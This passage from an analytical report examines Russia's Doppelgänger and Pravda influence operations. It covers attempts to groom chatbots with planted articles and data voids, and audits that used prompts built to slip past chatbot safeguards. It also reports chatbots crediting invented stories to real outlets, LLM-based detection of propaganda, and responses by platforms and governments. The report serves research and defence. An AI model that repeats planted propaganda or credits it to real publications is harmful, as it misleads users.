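Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain the citations better. Nearly all 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, whereas if the network had successfully groomed the models, they argue, its sites should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. Only four of the 34 used the sites to support a false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some answers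 that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues have good evidence on how the citations happen but less on intent. An operator could deliberately look for subjects that no reliable outlet covers. They consider this possibility and reply that the Pravda sites translate everything in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. That is a sensible argument about Pravda, but it would not apply to an operator who invents a specific story about 19 senators. Inventing a detail creates a data void, because no honest outlet will have written about it until somebody debunks it.

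Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, has since joined Alethea (Sadeghi, 2026, *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots*), so Alethea's warning and NewsGuard's findings are not entirely independent. Both companies also sell protection against the problem. The ISD study found only two links to Pravda sites in 300 answers, and Maristany de las Casas concluded there was too little data to say whether grooming was happening on a large scale.

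### How far the results apply to cloned sites

None of these tests used a Doppelgänger clone. The nearest case involves Le Point, one of the magazines the operation copies. A fake video with Le Point's logo claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Claude told NewsGuard's testers in April 2026 that the magazine had reported this, and cited a Pravda site. In July, Meta AI also credited Le Point with the story, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation.

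In both cases the chatbot attributed an invented report to a real publication, which is what Alethea fears from the October articles. Claude did so even though the page it cited belonged to a different site. The mistake would be easier to make with a clone, because the page is presented as Le Point's.

Chatbots may also be less likely to warn users about a claim if they mistake a clone for a real outlet such as Walla! or Le Parisien. Of the 30 answers in which the chatbots tested by Alyukov and colleagues cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim, two-thirds included a warning that it was unverified or linked to known disinformation. A July 2024 NewsGuard audit suggests that a plausible name can mislead chatbots. Ten chatbots repeated Storm-1516's stories 31.75% of the time, having failed to recognise that outlets such as the "Boston Times" were fake, though those models are now well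 out of date.

Developers can exclude known propaganda sites more easily than new clones. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose training data excluded the Pravda network, other domains under EU sanctions, and sites on lists of disinformation sources. A newly registered copy of Le Parisien would have passed that filter until somebody reported it.

On the other hand, Doppelgänger has far fewer pages for a chatbot to find than the Pravda network, with twelve indexed articles against millions. Twelve articles are much too few to noticeably affect a model's training. The clones may also rank poorly in searches, because search engines generally favour pages that many others link to, and the posts on X linked to throwaway domains rather than to the clones themselves.

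The October articles therefore probably pose a risk only when a question closely matches one of them, but for those questions the risk could be higher than the Pravda tests suggest. Alethea found no citation of the articles, but this is only mildly reassuring because chatbot conversations are private and researchers can't search them. Researchers could learn more by asking the main chatbots neutral and leading questions about each of the 12 articles.

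### Whether AI could detect the network

Language models can also help look for influence operations. In *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026) tested this on 1.26 million posts from X, Reddit and Telegram, most of them in German and collected around Germany's February 2025 election. They gave a model descriptions of known campaigns, including Doppelgänger, along with examples of legitimate criticism for contrast, and asked it to flag manipulative posts. Other software then grouped the flagged posts into 41 clusters by their underlying message. Posts in one cluster portrayed support for Ukraine as a betrayal of Germans.

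To check the model, a human rater judged 100 posts it had flagged and 100 it had not, without knowing which were which. The rater agreed with 66 of the 100 flags (a precision of 0.66). The model had flagged 92% of the posts in the sample that the rater considered manipulative (a recall of 0.92).

The recall figure overstates how well the model would do on the whole collection, where unflagged posts far outnumbered flagged ones. The two scores imply that the model missed about six manipulative posts among the 100 it had not flagged. If it flagged a tenth of all the posts, a share that Schneider and colleagues use when discussing their computing needs, the same error rate would mean about 83,000 manipulative posts caught and 68,000 missed. Recall would then be about 55%, so the method would miss nearly half of the manipulative posts. This is a rough estimate from a small sample.

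Schneider and colleagues' method would not catch the textless quote-posts. They collected their X posts by searching for politicians' names, the kind of search that Invisible Ink evades, and their model reads only text. They leave memes and other images to future work.

Although the seed posts contain text, the search would have missed a message about keeping a go-bag by the door because it doesn't mention a politician. The message also reads like a private fear, and the model already has difficulty distinguishing campaign messages from ordinary people's strong opinions. Even if the model had flagged all 50 or so seed posts, they could not have formed their own cluster, because the researchers set a minimum of 400 posts.

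An analyst could get around this by adding the quoted message to each quote-post before giving it to the model. But the same few messages would then appear tens of thousands of times, so an analyst could find the network by counting duplicates, without using a language model.

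## What platforms and governments did about it

X was the only company that could quickly remove the October posts. By 10 October 2026, a day after the last wave, it had suspended enough amplifier accounts to take down an estimated three-quarters of the quote-posts. No one else is known to have disrupted the wave while it was under way.

Losing these accounts was a small setback for the operators. Someone had created them in bulk two days before the first wave and could create more in the same way. A reply in a busy thread probably gets most of its readers within hours, so a suspension a day or two later comes after most of them have seen it. The seed posts were still online on 10 October, according to Alethea. Removing those 50 or so posts would have hurt the operators more, because the amplifiers would have had nothing left to quote.

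### The 13,000 accounts

On 14 October X announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected influence operations linked to Iran, Russia and China. The full statement, reproduced in enikos.gr's *Το X ανέστειλε περισσότερους από 13.000 λογαριασμούς σε επιχειρήσεις ξένης επιρροής* (2026), doesn't name any of the operations. X said the networks had used inauthentic accounts to post and amplify content about American politics, targeting candidates and public figures across the political spectrum. It didn't break the total down by country or give detailed evidence, as Khaama Press' *X Suspends More Than 13,000 Accounts in Suspected Iran, Russia and China* (2026) points out.

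It is therefore unknown whether the 13,000 accounts included any of Doppelgänger's. The timing makes it plausible, since X had suspended many of the amplifiers in the previous week. But X's description fits Matryoshka better, because Matryoshka attacked individual American candidates, which Doppelgänger did not do in the examples Alethea describes. X had also been suspending Matryoshka's accounts and, according to UA.News, removed 80% of those that Bloomberg had found spreading fakes about the midterms. Even if the total included all of Doppelgänger's thousand or so amplifiers, they would make up only about 8% of it.

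The total is also small by X's standards. The company told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam (Cluley, 2026, *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*). At that rate, X suspends 13,000 accounts about every nine minutes. Most of the 800 million were presumably ordinary spam accounts, which are much easier to identify than a foreign influence operation.

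X used to let outsiders check such announcements. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta, who analysed such data at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes how Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks just before the 2022 midterms. The researchers could see that 592,333 of the 705,864 posts, or 84%, had received no likes. DiResta contrasts this with a 2026 announcement in which X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. Without the data, nobody outside X could tell what the other accounts had done, and some politicians spoke as if all 200,000 had been campaigning against data centres. The announcement of 14 October also came without the data outsiders would need to check it.

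### How X responded to earlier warnings

X has an uneven record of acting on accounts and posts that others identify. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* (2024) tracks Russian and Chinese accounts that Meta had publicly named. Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices* (2024) tracks posts that 11 organisations reported together. *The Masquerade Continues* (Nazari, Kubs and colleagues, 2025) covers Poland's presidential election.

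| Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|
| November 2023: Meta names 90 X accounts from Russian and Chinese networks | X removed four by mid-February 2024, then 81 more about 12 days after a Washington Post story |
| September 2024: a joint report on 1,366 Doppelgänger posts, 663 of them still online | Seven of the 663 disappeared in three weeks |
| April 2025: a report on Doppelgänger posts about the Polish election | At least 321 more posts appeared in the next six weeks |
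| October 2026: Bloomberg asks X about Matryoshka accounts | X removed ten more |

In the Polish case, Alliance4Europe and Debunk.org sent X a report on posts from March and early April 2025, and X's representatives acknowledged it by email. Polish media covered the findings widely. But the operation continued through the first round of voting on 18 May, and at least four posts named a candidate the day before, when Polish law forbids campaigning.

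The 321 posts came from accounts with fewer than ten followers each, but other fake accounts quote-posted them more than 271,000 times, or about 840 times per post. Nazari and colleagues attributed the posts to Doppelgänger based on this behaviour. They also found mangled Polish or traces of Russian in 26 of 50 randomly sampled posts. One persona abbreviated the European Union as "ES", as a Russian would, instead of the Polish "UE".

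X had suspended about half of the accounts behind the 1,366 posts before the September 2024 report came out, so it could clearly find some of them. Its automatic systems may be good at catching accounts that behave like spammers, but a person has to read a report from outsiders and decide what to do. X may have fewer people to do that now. Experts cited by LB.ua say social networks have cut back their trust and safety work after years of conservative criticism that they restricted free speech.

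Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, has done better. After Alliance4Europe reported in January 2025 that Doppelgänger had spread to Bluesky, the platform's staff contacted the researchers and acted to remove the operation. Nazari and colleagues argue that if Bluesky can do this, X plausibly could too. The comparison is a little unfair, since X has far more accounts to police and the operators have more reason to keep coming back to it. But X's size does not explain why so many posts stayed up after researchers had given it a list.

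Meta removed 1,633 Facebook accounts and 703 pages linked to the operation in 2022, according to Proto Thema. Doppelgänger's operators still buy Facebook advertisements through single-use accounts. JISS found that Meta usually removes their Hebrew advertisements within 12 to 24 hours. An advertisement costs about $200 and may appear on thousands or tens of thousands of screens before Meta removes it, so prompt removal reduces the operators' audience but does not eliminate it.

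### Sanctions

The EU sanctioned SDA and Structura on 28 July 2023, and the US Treasury followed on 20 March 2024. These sanctions freeze whatever the companies own in the EU and the US and forbid businesses there to deal with them. The direct cost to SDA is probably modest, because its main client is in Moscow and can pay it there.

The operators need Western services, including domain names, servers and advertising. Sanctions can cut them off from these only if the seller knows who the customer is, and the operators buy under invented identities and through services that hide the buyer. They were still placing advertisements on Facebook in October 2025, more than a year after it became illegal for an American company to do business with SDA.

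Sanctions have been more useful as a legal basis for other measures. The US Justice Department moved to seize 32 of the operation's domains in September 2024 on two grounds. One was that people under sanctions were using American-based domains, according to SC Media, and the other was trademark infringement. A fake Washington Post site linked to real Post articles, and the department argued that such sites were likely to deceive visitors, according to DFRLab.

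### Why the seizures did not stop the October sites

The operators registered the three October addresses in May 2025, eight months after the seizures. A seizure warrant covers only the addresses listed in it, so it did not prevent anyone from later registering Le Parisien's name under another ending, as in leparisien[.]fans.

The operators had replaced their clones well before then. DFRLab found them using copies of Le Parisien, Le Point and Walla! in early 2025, within months of the seizures. That May they bought another set of addresses and left at least one showing only a server's test page. This also gave investigators little to act on, because a trademark complaint is easier to make against a convincing copy of Le Parisien than against a test page.

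The seizures may still have done the operation lasting harm, since many of its sites stopped working after Western governments intervened. Proto Thema reports that two of the sites that continued use Turkish domain names and that their administrators have ties to political circles that openly support Putin. A seizure does more damage to an invented outlet than to a clone, because the operators of an invented outlet have to build up a new name, while those of a clone can copy the same newspaper at a new address and use its reputation again.

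Seizing domains could not have stopped the Polish posts, because most of them linked to real articles, 91 of them on the financial site Bankier.pl, and the personas added the pro-Russian interpretation themselves.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act could be a stronger tool because it applies to the platforms. Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including those to elections. Nazari and colleagues argue that X failed to do so in Poland, and that the sanctions on SDA oblige X to block the operation's posts for users in the EU.

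These arguments come from campaigners, who word the second one cautiously, writing that X's failure "might constitute a violation". X could reply that researchers inferred SDA's involvement from the accounts' behaviour, and that it can't be expected to apply sanctions to every account that resembles Doppelgänger's. That would be a weaker excuse for leaving the posts up after a detailed report than for missing them in the first place.

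The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, partly over deceptive advertising and disinformation, which could cover Doppelgänger's paid posts. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other failings, including restricting researchers' access to data. Better access would make networks like the October one easier to find.

### The United States

In October 2026, before the midterms, American intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified report on Russian efforts, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). But the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

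The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated this work, had closed, and the FBI had made sweeping cuts. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps states protect their elections, had lost more than 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, according to ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections*. Ryan Macias, a former CISA consultant, called the agency "literally nonexistent" in election work from 2025 until mid-September 2026. CISA published a security plan 40 days before the vote, but election officials said this was too late, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026).

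States tried to make up for the loss of federal support themselves. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) describes officials who distrusted federal directives but feared criminal investigation if they ignored them. *I don't trust you* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes an August call in which Democratic election officials confronted Homeland Security leaders about weak support. This distrust matters because a warning about a foreign campaign is of little use to officials who doubt the sender's motives.

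The administration justifies the cuts mainly by arguing that earlier governments used the fight against disinformation as a pretext for censorship. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant when it announced in August 2025 that the center would close. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, has accused another closed body, the State Department's Global Engagement Center, of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. She prefers exposing foreign propaganda and answering it.

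DiResta, who helped run the research partnership that Rogers called the proxy, disputes the accusation. According to DiResta, the Global Engagement Center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media, and none contained a request to censor anything. The partnership judged nine worth passing to a platform. DiResta has an obvious interest in this argument, but the documents had been public for three years, so anyone could check the count. Critics also suspect a political motive for the cuts, which JISS attributes to resentment of the claim that Trump owed election victories to Russia.

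The censorship argument supports limiting what officials may ask platforms to do about Americans' speech, but it is a much weaker reason to stop tracking fake accounts run from Moscow. The redundancy claim has more support, since other agencies evidently continued to collect intelligence on Russia. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* reports that those agencies were following Russian, Iranian and Chinese influence efforts in October. But they had not replaced the center's ability to share what they knew.

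### The briefing on 15 October

The clearest failure was a classified briefing on foreign threats that was called off the day before Alethea published its findings. Officials from the FBI and the office of the Director of National Intelligence had planned it for election officials from around the country, and it would have been the first of its kind since 2024. The Jordanian news site Khaberni, relaying CNN, reports that the invitations went out only two days in advance. The secure video call didn't work, and the organisers gave up after 15 to 30 minutes without much explanation.

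They later rescheduled the briefing and held it successfully, according to HeadTopics' *Debilidad en canales de inteligencia electoral de EE.UU*. Although the failure is evidence of how far the system had decayed, the delay probably made no difference to Doppelgänger. UNN cited current and former officials who said these briefings provide background and are not meant to prompt immediate action. A county election official also can't remove a post from X or close a fake French newspaper.

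Analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation by 9:30 p.m. Eastern time on election night (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). This is only mildly reassuring, because Doppelgänger's posts could easily have circulated unreported.

### Israel

The head of Shin Bet and President Isaac Herzog both warned publicly of hostile efforts to influence Israel's vote. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections*, 49.4% of Israelis expected foreign interference, and 56.5% expected people inside the country to make improper attempts to influence the vote.

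Yet the State Comptroller, who audits the government, reported in June 2026 that Israel was "completely unprepared". Independent experts cited by Ifrah made the same criticism, saying the country had no national policy on foreign influence and no authority responsible for countering it. David Siman Tov of INSS called this a conceptual failure, saying the state protected its infrastructure but neglected what people were being led to believe.

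Shin Bet had reportedly classified foreign interference as a top-level threat by July and sent staff abroad to learn from countries with similar problems. It also worked with the private company that reportedly stopped a Russian effort two days before the vote. But a private company, ClearSky, documented the months of articles on the fake Walla! site, which suggests that the critics were right that no authority was in charge.

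Israel's Shin Bet also asked Russia to stop in 2023, according to internal documents cited by JISS, and SDA listed the request among its achievements when it asked the Kremlin for more money. Daniel Rakov of JISS advises against asking again. He recommends acting against the servers, companies and people behind the operation, for which Shin Bet and the National Cyber Directorate would need wider powers.

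### France

Unlike Israel, France has a specialised body, VIGINUM, that searches public online material for foreign influence campaigns and publishes some of what it finds. It was created in 2021 under the prime minister's national security secretariat. By August 2026, a French state agency had accused Russia of disinformation about the 2027 election.

VIGINUM's main contribution is to distinguish foreign influence from domestic activity. This was useful in October, when its finding of limited foreign influence made it harder to blame the riots on Russia. VIGINUM cannot take down posts or websites itself, so it depends on platforms, courts and domain companies to act. French officials exposed a fake Le Parisien website in 2023, and two years later the operators bought another web address to imitate the same newspaper.

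France also has more time to respond than the United States and Israel had. Alethea published the French clones' addresses six months before the presidential vote, which should be long enough for the publishers or the government to challenge them. The operators can buy new addresses, but they would then have to use them close to the election, when French researchers will be looking for them.

### Whether exposure works

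Publishing the details of an operation lets platforms remove the accounts, publishers complain about the domains, and readers learn to check web addresses. Lisa Kaplan told SC Media in 2024 that public attribution also helps influencers whom Russian operatives might approach without saying who they are.

Exposure can also waste the operators' time. After the Justice Department published its affidavit, some of the Stormkiller accounts turned to defending Russia, which left the operators less time for the American election. Even so, 70 of the network's 77 accounts were still active when Alethea described them.

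A common worry is that exposing an operation teaches its operators what to change. JISS reports that on Facebook, Doppelgänger's operators began putting the words of their political posts inside pictures because text had made the posts easier for platforms to detect. On X, Nazari and colleagues saw no change in the operation's behaviour between the first joint report in September 2024 and the Polish election. The operators used Invisible Ink again in October 2026, two and a half years after Alethea had exposed it.

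The most likely reason for the difference is that Meta was removing the operators' posts within a day, while X left many of the reported ones online. The operators had little reason to abandon a method that still worked. This suggests that enforcement changes the operators' behavior more than exposure does, and that their continued use of a known technique is a sign of weak enforcement.

The other drawback of publicity is that SDA uses it to impress its client. Rakov acknowledges that even the JISS study could help the company do this, but he thinks academic research impresses the Kremlin less than an official appeal from Israel.
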